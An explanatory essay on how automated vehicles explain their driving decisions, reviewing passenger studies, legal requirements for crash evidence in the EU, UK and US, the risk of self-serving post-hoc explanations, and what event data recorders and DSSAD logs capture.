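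Passengers were significantly more anxious on the half-wrong ride than on either of the others, and significantly more eager to take over than on the vague ride. They rated the vague ride about a point safer than the half-wrong ride, but this difference was not statistically significant. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), the preprint, claimed in its summary that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety, which the same data do not support. The experiment therefore shows that vague explanations can keep passengers calmer than half-wrong ones, but it is only weak evidence that they make passengers feel safer.

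One participant's comment suggests how this works. When the explanations used general words such as "vehicle" and "road user", the participant felt that the car understood its surroundings better, because its explanations were correct. But "vehicle" is correct even when the software has mistaken a car for a van. Omeiza and colleagues did not set the number of mistakes behind the vague explanations, and passengers would have heard the same words whether there were none or dozens. Vague wording can make a faulty system seem safer because it hides the faults while passengers still see the car driving well.

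Vague explanations did no better than specific ones that were nearly always right. Six of the 39 participants called the vague ones unintelligible, and one wanted to hear whether the light was red or green. The vague explanations did not save time either, since "traffic sign" is no shorter than "red light".

The passengers' anxiety on the half-wrong ride was also reasonable because, as far as they could tell, the car was misidentifying half of what it described. They could not know that the researchers had made the mistakes harmless. On a real road, confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist could lead the car to predict the wrong path for that person.

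### Wrong explanations of correct driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, kept the driving the same and changed only the explanation. They showed each of 232 people short videos of nine simulated driving scenes in three versions, with the explanation displayed on the dashboard and spoken aloud. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third also gave the wrong action, "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

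| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant. Explanations that stated a wrong action lowered satisfaction and confidence by almost half a point more if the action would have caused an accident. People preferred to take control in scenes they considered more dangerous, whichever explanation they heard.

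Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower when only the explanation had changed, but it is sensible to judge the driving partly by the explanation. If the car announces a cyclist and the passenger sees a pedestrian, the perception software may have made a mistake, which matters for safety. Or a separate captioning component may have chosen the wrong word for something the software perceived correctly, which matters much less. The passenger can't tell which error occurred from the explanation, because it is the same in both cases.

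The mistakes were probably easier to notice in the study than they would be in a car, because participants saw each scene three times with different explanations, whereas a passenger sees it once and may be reading. Kaufman and colleagues also cite Cabitza and colleagues, who found that people without expert knowledge tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway.

In this experiment, an explanation also counted as accurate if it merely matched the visible scene. If a driving VLA slowed for a junction but its explanation gave the reason as a pedestrian who was standing there, that explanation would count as accurate, and the passenger would see nothing to contradict it. The experiment shows that people react badly to visible mistakes, but it doesn't show that they can detect a false cause.

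### How people rate explanations

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) tests more directly what ratings measure. It evaluates CEMA, which finds causes by re-running a scene in simulation. Gyevnar and colleagues first asked 54 people to watch animations of an automated car in four traffic scenes and explain its behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scene, they saw ten explanations from a pool of five by CEMA and the 25 human ones that had been rated highest.

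CEMA's explanations scored 0.16 points higher on average than the human ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers did not highlight which explanations came from CEMA, the difference was 0.22 points and significant. This is a good result for readability because the comparison was with the best human answers. People who had already seen the explanations reported slightly more trust in automated vehicles, by 0.11 points, than people who had not.

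We can learn much less about faithfulness from the ratings. CEMA worked from the car's own planner, while the human writers had only watched an animation and were guessing. Their explanations scored almost as well, so a high rating doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

Mentioning a purpose in particular seems to raise ratings. For example, when a passenger asks why the car will change lanes, CEMA can answer that this "will decrease the time to goal". *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) compared human explanations of 14 scenes. The best predictor of whether people rated an explanation as good and trustworthy was how much they thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This held even when the writer had been asked for a mechanism or a counterfactual.

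A statement of purpose can be faithful if the planner scores trajectories by how soon they reach the destination. But a network trained to copy human driving may have no such score. Montese and colleagues' policy graph wrongly gave a lane change as the purpose of some braking, and people might have liked that explanation too.

Omeiza and colleagues also mention earlier research in which placebo explanations, which contain no real information, had positive effects similar to those of real explanations. A company that chose explanations by passenger satisfaction could therefore end up with ones that please passengers but give them no real information about the car's decisions.

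### What passengers ask

Researchers decided what to explain in all these experiments, but Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) let participants choose in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. Seventeen licensed drivers watched six 30-second videos from inside what they believed was an automated car. Two of the videos showed crashes and two showed near-crashes. After each video, the drivers typed questions to the car, and a hidden researcher typed the answers.

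They asked more than 300 questions:

| What they wanted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To know what happens after an incident and whether to trust the car again | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| To know what such cars can do and how they work | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| To check a theory about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| To challenge a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
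| To know the car's surroundings and condition | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

A single sentence about why the car braked would answer few of these questions. People typically followed each main question with three or four more. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane, learned that it was avoiding a vehicle behind, and then asked whether it could have moved right instead. This follow-up was counterfactual, although most people did not phrase their questions that way. The video showed only the view ahead, so some questions were about things a real passenger could have seen or felt.

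In a second experiment, 83 people watched videos of crashes and near-crashes and took a multiple-choice quiz about what happened. Some also got a written explanation, the chance to question a language model, or both. Those who got both understood the car's decisions better than those who got neither or could only ask questions. This is evidence that a conversation with the model works better if it starts from a written explanation.

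But the videos came from a study of human drivers, and Molaei and colleagues rewrote experts' descriptions of the events as if the car were speaking. No automated driving system was involved, so the account that taught participants more about the events could not have been faithful to any software's decisions. Understanding what happened on the road is useful to a passenger, but it differs from understanding why the software acted.

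### Which outcomes the experiments measured

| Study | Satisfaction | Trust | Correct prediction | Correct intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Feelings while driving | Acceptance of the car | No | No, but measured safe driving |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Comments only | Perceived safety and anxiety | No | No, only the wish to take over |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Yes | Comfort and confidence | No | No, only a preference for control |
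| *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* | Ratings of quality | Yes | No | No |
| *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* | Ratings of quality | Ratings of trustworthiness | No | No |
| Molaei and colleagues | No | No | No, but tested understanding of past events | No |

Wanting to take over is different from correctly deciding to do so. In the experiments by Kaufman and Omeiza, the car always drove properly, so intervening would never have helped, and Omeiza and colleagues did not allow it. To measure correct decisions, researchers would have to include rides in which the car is about to fail.

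Suppose a car is about to fail in 10 of 20 test rides. With specific explanations, a passenger presses the stop button in 8 of the 10 failing rides and 3 of the 10 safe ones. With soothing explanations, she presses it in 2 of the failing rides and none of the safe ones. She would probably report more trust in the car when its explanations were soothing, but she would make 12 correct decisions instead of 15 and sit through 8 failures instead of 2. It would be easier to test how well passengers predict the car's behavior. Researchers could pause a video, ask what the car will do next, and compare the answers of people who had heard different explanations.

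People may also behave differently when they can get hurt. Nobody in these experiments was in a moving vehicle, and Omeiza and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator lacked the feeling of motion. Someone who feels the car brake hard may pay more attention to the explanation, or be too alarmed to take it in.

There is little evidence from real vehicles. *Safety and security perception in shared autonomous shuttles* combined an online survey of 66 people with a preliminary field study of 12. In both, participants preferred concise messages suited to the situation, and judged brief combinations of sound and visuals most effective for announcing manoeuvres and emergencies. This supports keeping messages short, but the samples were small, and preferences don't show which messages help passengers make better decisions.

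### Is reassurance enough?

A company could reply that passengers need reassurance rather than the causes of the car's decisions. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no steering wheel and no duty to watch the road. If "slowing for traffic" keeps her calm and the car drives well, a list of causes would only give her more to worry about. This argument is persuasive for an uneventful ride. Molaei and colleagues noticed that people had few or no questions about videos in which nothing went wrong.

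The argument for simpler explanations is much less persuasive when the person in the car may have to act on them. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that some automated driving systems let the driver do other things but require her to take over if the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. If a message hides signs of trouble, she has no reason to get ready. Even a taxi passenger may have to decide whether to press a stop button, get out or book the same service again.

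A reassuring explanation also fails when it hides a dangerous fault. In the Tempe crash, the message "object ahead" would have been true from the first radar detection until the impact. A more specific display would have shown the software repeatedly changing its label for Herzberg, which would have given a watching operator a reason to brake.

After an incident, a passenger will want details that a soothing message leaves out. One of Molaei's participants asked, "Was the light green when you turned?" If the car had announced only a "traffic sign", she could not have worked out the answer from that message.

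## What must a court be able to establish?

To decide a claim, a court has to establish the facts on which liability depends, but it does not need to know everything about why a car crashed. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024) works through an invented British dispute to show how many such facts there can be.

A car is driving itself in the rain while its user reads a book. Signs a kilometre back warned of roadworks, but passing traffic had covered them in mud. The car hits a bollard about 10 metres before the roadworks. It had slowed down but had not stopped or warned the user, who is slightly injured. The manual and the car's screen both had instructions not to use the system in roadworks, so the insurer blames the user for 80 per cent of the accident, which would cut a £10,000 claim to £2,000.

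The user sues, and the manufacturer denies that the car was driving itself. The manufacturer adds that if it was driving itself, the user had let it do so in conditions it was not designed for, and that even a careful driver would have hit the bollard in that weather.

### Which evidence answers which question?

Four kinds of evidence might help the court: a log of what happened; a counterfactual test, which re-runs the software with one fact changed; design documents, including risk assessments, test results and instructions; and a short plain-language explanation, such as "rain hid the bollard until it was too late".

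| Question | Log | Counterfactual test | Design documents | Plain-language account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the car driving itself? | Yes, if accurate | No | No | No |
| What did the system perceive? | Yes, if it includes the system's labels | Partly, by replaying the sensor data | No | No |
| Was the car defective? | Shows one failure | Shows when the failure recurs | Yes, together with failure rates | No |
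| Was the maker or the user careless? | Shows what the user did | No | Yes | Only as evidence of what the user had been told |
| Did the defect or carelessness cause the crash? | Gives the order of events | Yes | No | Only if tests support it |
| Would a safer design have avoided it? | Supplies speeds and distances | Yes | Show what alternatives existed | No |
| Would a careful driver have avoided it? | Supplies speeds and distances | Not needed | No | No |

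The log matters most for the first step, proving that the car was driving itself, because the user's claim fails without that proof. The court also needs video or witnesses to judge what the system perceived. A log might show that the software labelled the bollard "spray" until the car was 15 metres away, but it would not show whether a person could have recognised it sooner.

To establish whether a fault caused a crash, a court needs a counterfactual test. Suppose a car hit a wet bollard, and its software had two faults: it could not read muddy signs, and it detected wet bollards late. If an expert replays the approach with clean signs and the car still hits the bollard, the sign fault did not cause this crash, however dangerous it may be elsewhere. If the car stops once the expert corrects the detection fault, that fault caused the crash, in the usual legal sense that the crash would not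 have happened but for it.

Whether a careful driver would have avoided the bollard is mostly a matter of distances. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared on the wet road needs

13.9 × 1.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 40 metres

to stop. If the bollard was visible from 45 metres, this driver would have stopped in time. If it was visible only from 35 metres, the driver would have hit it at about 26 km/h. The figures are invented, but the court could answer this question with a good measurement of visibility and no explanation of the neural network at all.

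Testing a safer design is harder because the expert must change only the feature in dispute. Uber's reconstruction of the Tempe crash did not do this.

### What lawyers need from an explanation

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that a useful explanation lets an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the decision. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. In the bollard case, the third question might be why the same car had stopped for an identical bollard the day before.

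They also observe that the law requires an explanation only when the decision affected someone else, there is some use in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is reason to suspect a mistake. A car suddenly leaving an empty road is reason enough to suspect one. Under strict liability, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer chose the design.

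In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger start from what a claimant has to prove. A claimant suing a manufacturer must prove that a defect caused the harm, such as a failed sensor or a system not adequately trained for the roads it drove on. A claimant suing a user must usually prove that a breach of duty caused the harm. A court may therefore want failure rates for the whole fleet, since one crash does not show how often or in what conditions a system fails.

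Courts may also need what Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations, which are evidence of the information the system or its maker gave people before and during the drive. If the car in the bollard case displayed "roadworks ahead: take over now", the user's failure to respond could be careless. If it displayed nothing, the user had reason to think reading was allowed. Even a false message such as "road clear", which would be useless as an explanation of the car's behaviour, would be good evidence of why the user kept reading.

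Buiten and colleagues add that courts do not always need to know exactly what happened inside the software. Courts can instead ask whether the manufacturer tested it for the environment where it was used and marketed it responsibly. Buiten and colleagues want to require manufacturers to explain how they dealt with unpredictable behaviour, so that they cannot defend themselves with "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know". If a reasonable and more explainable alternative existed, a court might even count that against the manufacturer's design.

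*What to Explain and How?* (Xu, Zhan and Taylor, 2024) reviews 31 papers and classes 15 as about lawyers' requirements for explanations in cases involving autonomous cars. These requirements include accuracy, relevance to the legal issue, freedom from bias and faithfulness. Xu and colleagues warn that language models, which could write such explanations, may invent facts that look correct.

This research is better at identifying what lawyers ought to need than at showing what helps them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues drew on discussions among legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, Buiten and colleagues reasoned from the law, and Xu and colleagues reviewed other papers. None of them gave judges or lawyers different explanations of the same crash and tested whether they reached the right conclusion.

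Sources also disagree about how much explanation to expect. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems meet the standard of explanation that the law applies to people, which they consider generally feasible but sometimes burdensome. A British government policy paper similarly called for self-driving cars to be explainable enough to be held accountable as human drivers are. Pattinson and colleagues reply that the rules of evidence make this impossible, because a post-hoc explanation only estimates what the software did.

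They compare such explanations to hearsay, in which a witness repeats what someone else said. The comparison is fair as a warning, but English civil courts admit hearsay, so a judge would decide how much weight to give the explanation rather than exclude it. Human drivers also give inaccurate reasons for what they did. Lawyers can cross-examine a driver, but they cannot put the driver back in the same situation repeatedly with one fact changed. An expert can do this with software if someone has kept the right version and the sensor data.

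### The European Union: making the manufacturer produce evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes who has to explain a crash. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must judge this by considering all the circumstances, including any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

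The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian in an EU country that has adopted the directive:

1. The pedestrian presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as video of the car failing to brake.
2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present it in an easily understandable form.
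3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
5. If she still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it is to presume is likely.

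The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, so it may need a good explanation more than the claimant does. This helps the claimant, because the manufacturer has the software and the data. But the duty to disclose evidence covers only what the manufacturer already has, so it does not require the manufacturer to record what its system perceives.

Under other provisions, a car is not defective merely because a better version came out later, so a successful replay with next year's software would not prove a defect. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale if it came from software under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict that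 defence.

The directive covers injury and some property damage, but not damage to the defective product itself. If the bollard crash had happened in the EU, the user could claim under the directive for the injury but not for the dented car.

A correction published in May 2026 applies the new EU Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. This includes products from 9 December, the deadline for member states to adopt the directive in national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so when a car first went on sale or into use can decide which rules apply. The two regimes will overlap for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

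Countries were slow to adopt the directive into national law. By June 2026, Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported, only Hungary had passed its law and ten other countries had published drafts. In late October, Legal 500 described Germany as having taken significant steps and Spain as still at an early stage. Five days before the deadline, the law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had published no draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would be on time. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a country is late, its courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law allows.

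A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in other liability claims involving AI. The European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

Someone injured by an autonomous vehicle cannot rely on the EU's AI Act for an explanation of the car's decision. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. But under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, most of its duties, including Article 13, do not apply directly to AI in products covered by certain older safety laws, such as the rules for approving motor vehicles. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions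 about them, but it covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not a car's decision to brake.

### The United Kingdom: a careful driver and a trusted computer

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Pattinson and colleagues see this as a "reasonable AV standard", like the reasonable person standard in negligence law. It focuses on how the car drives, so it seems that claimants would not have to investigate the car's neural network.

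Section 2 of the Act sets out the aims of the safety principles that officials will use to decide which vehicles to authorise. It does not make a manufacturer liable for damages whenever a car drives worse than a careful human. A court might adopt that standard in a negligence case, but no British court had yet decided such a case when Pattinson and colleagues wrote. In 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

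In a negligence claim, courts traditionally look at how carefully the manufacturer designed and made the product. A manufacturer with excellent procedures can therefore win even if the product injured someone. This makes design documents important, and the manufacturer holds them.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability for defective products without proof of negligence, but defines a product as goods or electricity. Pattinson and colleagues conclude that a claimant could not use the Act to claim for defective AI in a car. That is debatable because the car itself is plainly goods, so a claimant could argue that bad software makes the whole car defective. The uncertainty is still a disadvantage compared with EU law, which explicitly counts software as a product.

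English law also presumes that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 1999, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement, and courts went back to the older presumption that mechanical instruments work correctly. The dangers of this presumption became notorious through the Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system called Horizon made it look as if people running post offices had lost or stolen money.

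In the bollard case, suppose the log records that the user took control two seconds before impact, and the user denies it. The court starts by assuming the log is right. The user has to find evidence of a fault in a system that belongs to the other side, and may need an expert and further data just to raise a doubt.

The presumption that a record is accurate should not extend to the faithfulness of an explanation. A computer can work perfectly and still produce a heat map that highlights the wrong part of an image. Pattinson and colleagues fear that a court unfamiliar with these methods could give such evidence too much weight.

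In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice began gathering evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal proceedings. A reform limited to criminal cases would help a person accused of dangerous driving but not someone claiming damages after a crash.

### The United States: testing the expert's method

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in United States federal courts. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has stated expressly that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

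These conditions suit disputes about explanations well. If a manufacturer's expert used guided backpropagation to argue that the car had recognised a pedestrian, the opposing lawyer could raise a serious objection to the method's reliability, because its heat maps failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. An expert who replayed the recorded scene with and without the pedestrian would have a stronger case, but would still need to show that the replay used the same software and reproduced the original drive.

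Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering a machine's output without one. Proposed Rule 707 would require such output to meet Rule 702's reliability conditions if they would apply to the same evidence given as expert testimony. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026.

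The proposed rule was not in force at the end of 2026. The Supreme Court must send an amendment to the federal rules to Congress by 1 May for it to take effect on 1 December of the same year, so the earliest the rule could take effect was December 2027. The rule would probably make little difference in a major crash case, where both sides would call experts anyway. It could matter more in a smaller case if someone offered an automatically generated crash report without an expert. Many crash claims go to state courts, which have their own rules of evidence.

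State law also determines what counts as a defect. Many states require a person claiming a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In those states, a claimant who has a faithful account of why the car failed to brake still needs engineering evidence that a practical alternative would have braked.

### Explanations from a party that wants to win

All three legal systems let manufacturers explain their own software. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this defeats the purpose of a post-hoc explanation. An engineer fixing a car wants the explanation that best reveals the fault, but a manufacturer defending a lawsuit wants one that its opponent can't successfully challenge.

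The manufacturer need not lie, because it can choose among several defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result: the explanation method, its settings, the precise model and the set of cases with which the method compares the decision. They demonstrated the problem on tables of personal and medical data rather than on driving:

- On data about diabetes patients, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model.
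- On German credit data, each person's result had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from those of a model trained on random answers.

The choice of comparison cases is particularly easy to exploit. Suppose the car braked at only 1 m/s² as it approached the bollard, and the average in the manufacturer's records was 4 m/s² for all approaches to obstacles and 1.2 m/s² for those in rain. Compared with all approaches, the shortfall is 3 m/s², and SHAP might attribute most of it to rain. If the comparison includes only rainy approaches, the shortfall is just 0.2 m/s², and rain gets a score of zero because it was raining in every case.

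Both calculations would be correct. A manufacturer could use the first to blame the weather. It could also use the second to argue that rain had no effect, which would hide how weakly its cars brake in the rain. The court could not determine from either score whether the car would have stopped on a dry road.

Counterfactuals can be chosen selectively too. "The car would have stopped if the rain had been lighter" and "the car would have stopped if it had been driving 10 km/h slower" can both be true, but the first makes the failure to stop sound like bad luck, while the second makes it sound like bad driving.

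Bordt and colleagues claim that a complex model generally has no unique true reason for its decision. This is convincing for broad questions, such as which factor mattered most, because the answer depends on how one measures importance. It is less convincing for narrow questions, such as whether a given version of the software would have stopped for a particular bollard if the rain had been lighter by a stated amount. That question has an answer, even if finding it takes many runs. A court can limit the manufacturer's choices by specifying the question before anyone selects a method for answering it.

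### Can opposing experts solve the problem?

Courts routinely deal with witnesses who have a stake in the outcome. The claimant's expert can ask why the manufacturer chose one set of comparison cases, repeat the analysis with another and show the judge how the result changes. If an explanation changes with every reasonable choice of cases, the judge can give it little weight.

Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner could make some of these checks, such as whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions. But they argue that an examiner who can run the model can test its decisions directly and doesn't need the manufacturer's explanation. This seems right for establishing causation, though the explanation may still suggest what to test, and someone has to put the results into language a judge can use. The court should not treat the manufacturer's explanation as a substitute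 for the tests.

Direct testing also depends on trusting the company. In the most limited arrangement that Bordt and colleagues consider, the examiner submits cases and the company returns the decisions without showing how it computed them. In a crash case, the claimant would need proof that the company was running the version that drove the car. Even full access to the code and training data may not be enough, because an examiner could need a lot of time and staff to investigate a system that a large team built.

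Finding an expert may also be difficult. Pattinson and colleagues point out that only the developers of a unique system may know it well enough to give evidence about it. According to the British law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, describes AI systems as hard to explain even for experts who have the technical details. An outside expert may still be able to measure when a car brakes without understanding every part of its network.

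Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to handing over source code than to running agreed tests. An expert could choose the test scenes and observe the results at the manufacturer's premises without copying the model. The European Union's directive requires courts to consider trade secrets when deciding whether disclosure is proportionate, and lets them order measures to keep disclosed secrets confidential. Secrecy therefore affects how a manufacturer discloses evidence, but does not automatically excuse it from disclosure. In Britain, Pattinson and colleagues expect manufacturers to resist disclosure on grounds of commercial sensitivity, cost or the volume of data.

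Cost is harder to overcome. According to a Council of the EU document, victims of AI systems could face very high initial costs and much longer proceedings than in other cases, and may give up their claims. The user in the bollard case has minor injuries, so paying an expert to reconstruct a neural network could easily cost more than the claim is worth. If the user cannot afford an expert, the court is more likely to accept the manufacturer's explanation.

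Pattinson and colleagues suggest presuming that an automated vehicle is responsible for any crash it is involved in, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The manufacturer already has the data it would need to do so. Under this presumption, manufacturers or insurers would sometimes pay for accidents that the car did not cause, and some companies might decide not to sell such cars in Britain. For small claims, the presumption may still be fairer than making an injured person pay to find out what the software did.

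## What do vehicles record, and what can insurers obtain?

In most crash claims, an insurer looks at the evidence, decides who was at fault and makes an offer, and the claim never reaches a judge. As Pattinson and colleagues point out, a British insurer will therefore be the first to assess whether a self-driving car drove as well as a careful human. That assessment depends on what the car recorded and on who will hand the record over.

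Automated vehicles produce three kinds of records. The event data recorder stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the automated driving system was in control. The manufacturer's own logs contain the other recorded data.

| | Event data recorder | DSSAD | Maker's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Speed, pedals, seat belts, airbags | Times when the system started, stopped, asked for a takeover or gave way to the driver | Sensor data, detected objects, planned trajectories, software version |
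| For how long | Usually the last 5 seconds before a crash | Months, until new entries replace old ones | As long as the maker chooses, unless the law requires more |
| Who holds it | Whoever has the car | Whoever has the car, and sometimes the maker | The maker |
| What it can answer | How did the car move? | Was the system driving? | What did the system perceive and plan? |

### The event data recorder

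In the United States, 49 CFR Part 563 sets the format of event data recorders in cars and light trucks. The regulation does not require makers to fit one, but a campaign group quoted in *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the latest amendment by the road safety regulator NHTSA, said over 99 per cent of vehicles have one. The recorder must store speed, throttle or accelerator position, whether the brake was on, whether the driver's seat belt was fastened, the timing of the front airbags and the change in speed during the impact. It must store steering only if the maker already records it. None of the listed items shows whether an automated driving system was engaged, though some makers also store the status of driver assistance in recorders that NHTSA has studied.

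In most cars, a data recorder must save the 5 seconds before a crash, with two samples a second. NHTSA's research found that this was often too short for crashes at junctions or crashes in which a car left the road. The new requirement is 20 seconds with ten samples a second, but it will reach the fleet slowly, applying to a quarter of each large maker's output from September 2028 and all of it from September 2031. Makers had objected that they would need more memory, and more backup power to save the data if the crash cut the electricity. Their trade association warned that the original 2027 date might have led some makers to disable recorders, which is legal because recorders are optional.

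The brake entry in these records can mislead someone who reads them after an automated car has crashed. Part 563 defines the entry by whether someone pressed the pedal, but an automated driving system can brake without moving the pedal. An entry of "brake off" therefore does not prove that the car failed to brake. The speed samples are better evidence of whether the car braked.

The recorder only has to save its data if an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Suppose a 1,900 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and carries her along. The car slows by about 50 × 75 ÷ 1,975 = 1.9 km/h, far below the threshold, so a recorder that met only the minimum could store nothing about a fatal crash. UN Regulation 160, the international equivalent, adds a trigger for cars with devices that protect pedestrians, such as a bonnet that springs up.

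Regulation 160, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event from the data it covers. This protects privacy, but an insurer must use other evidence to show that the record belongs to the crash in question.

### The DSSAD and the new UN regulation

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020), created the first DSSAD requirement. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes as taking over the driving task on motorway-type roads.

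The DSSAD must make a dated entry, accurate to within a second, when the automated driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It also makes an entry when the event data recorder triggers, which lets an investigator match the undated crash data to a date and time. The software version at each entry must be identifiable. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a footnote to the regulation, one country equates 2,500 entries with six months of use.

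The entries don't show what the car detected. TRL, a British transport research company, compares the DSSAD to an aircraft's black box, but an aircraft's recorders hold far more than a list of who was flying and when.

The United Nations' original framework called for recorded data that could help "establish the cause of any crash" (quoted in slides by Doherty, 2021). By 2022 the aim was narrower. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the DSSAD's main purposes were to monitor safety and to identify when the system was in control. Insurers could use the data to decide liability, but the working party did not design the requirements for that purpose.

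The next regulation comes closer to the original aim. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation for automated driving systems in general (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The notice from United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives it the draft number 185. It counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules object. The United States is not part of that agreement, but a parallel global technical regulation exists for countries that, like it, let makers certify their own vehicles.

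GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the recommendations behind Regulation 185's annex on the DSSAD, which call for dated entries, as before, and a continuous record of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around an event such as a collision. In February 2026 the experts approved definitions for recording detected objects but put off deciding what event data recorder automated vehicles should carry, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). An April correction, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), required images from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it. The experts changed the data-recording clauses again before the vote, so the final wording may differ from April's.

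If those items are kept, an insurer could see the car's camera view of the road and perhaps learn which objects the system detected. Part of the maker's log would then be in a legally required record.

### One crash in three records

Suppose a car with an automated lane keeping system is travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, on a wet motorway at night. It hits a van that has broken down in its lane and injures the van's driver. Assume the vehicles' recorders follow today's rules.

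| Before impact | DSSAD | Event data recorder | Maker's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 minutes | System switched on | | Software version |
| 6 seconds | | | Radar detects a stationary object 120 metres ahead |
| 5 seconds | | 72 km/h, pedals untouched | Camera network labels the object an overhead sign |
| 4.5 to 0.5 seconds | | 72 km/h in every sample | Planner ignores overhead signs and holds the speed |
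| Impact | Collision detected, event data recorder triggered | Sudden change in speed, airbags fire | Label still "overhead sign" |

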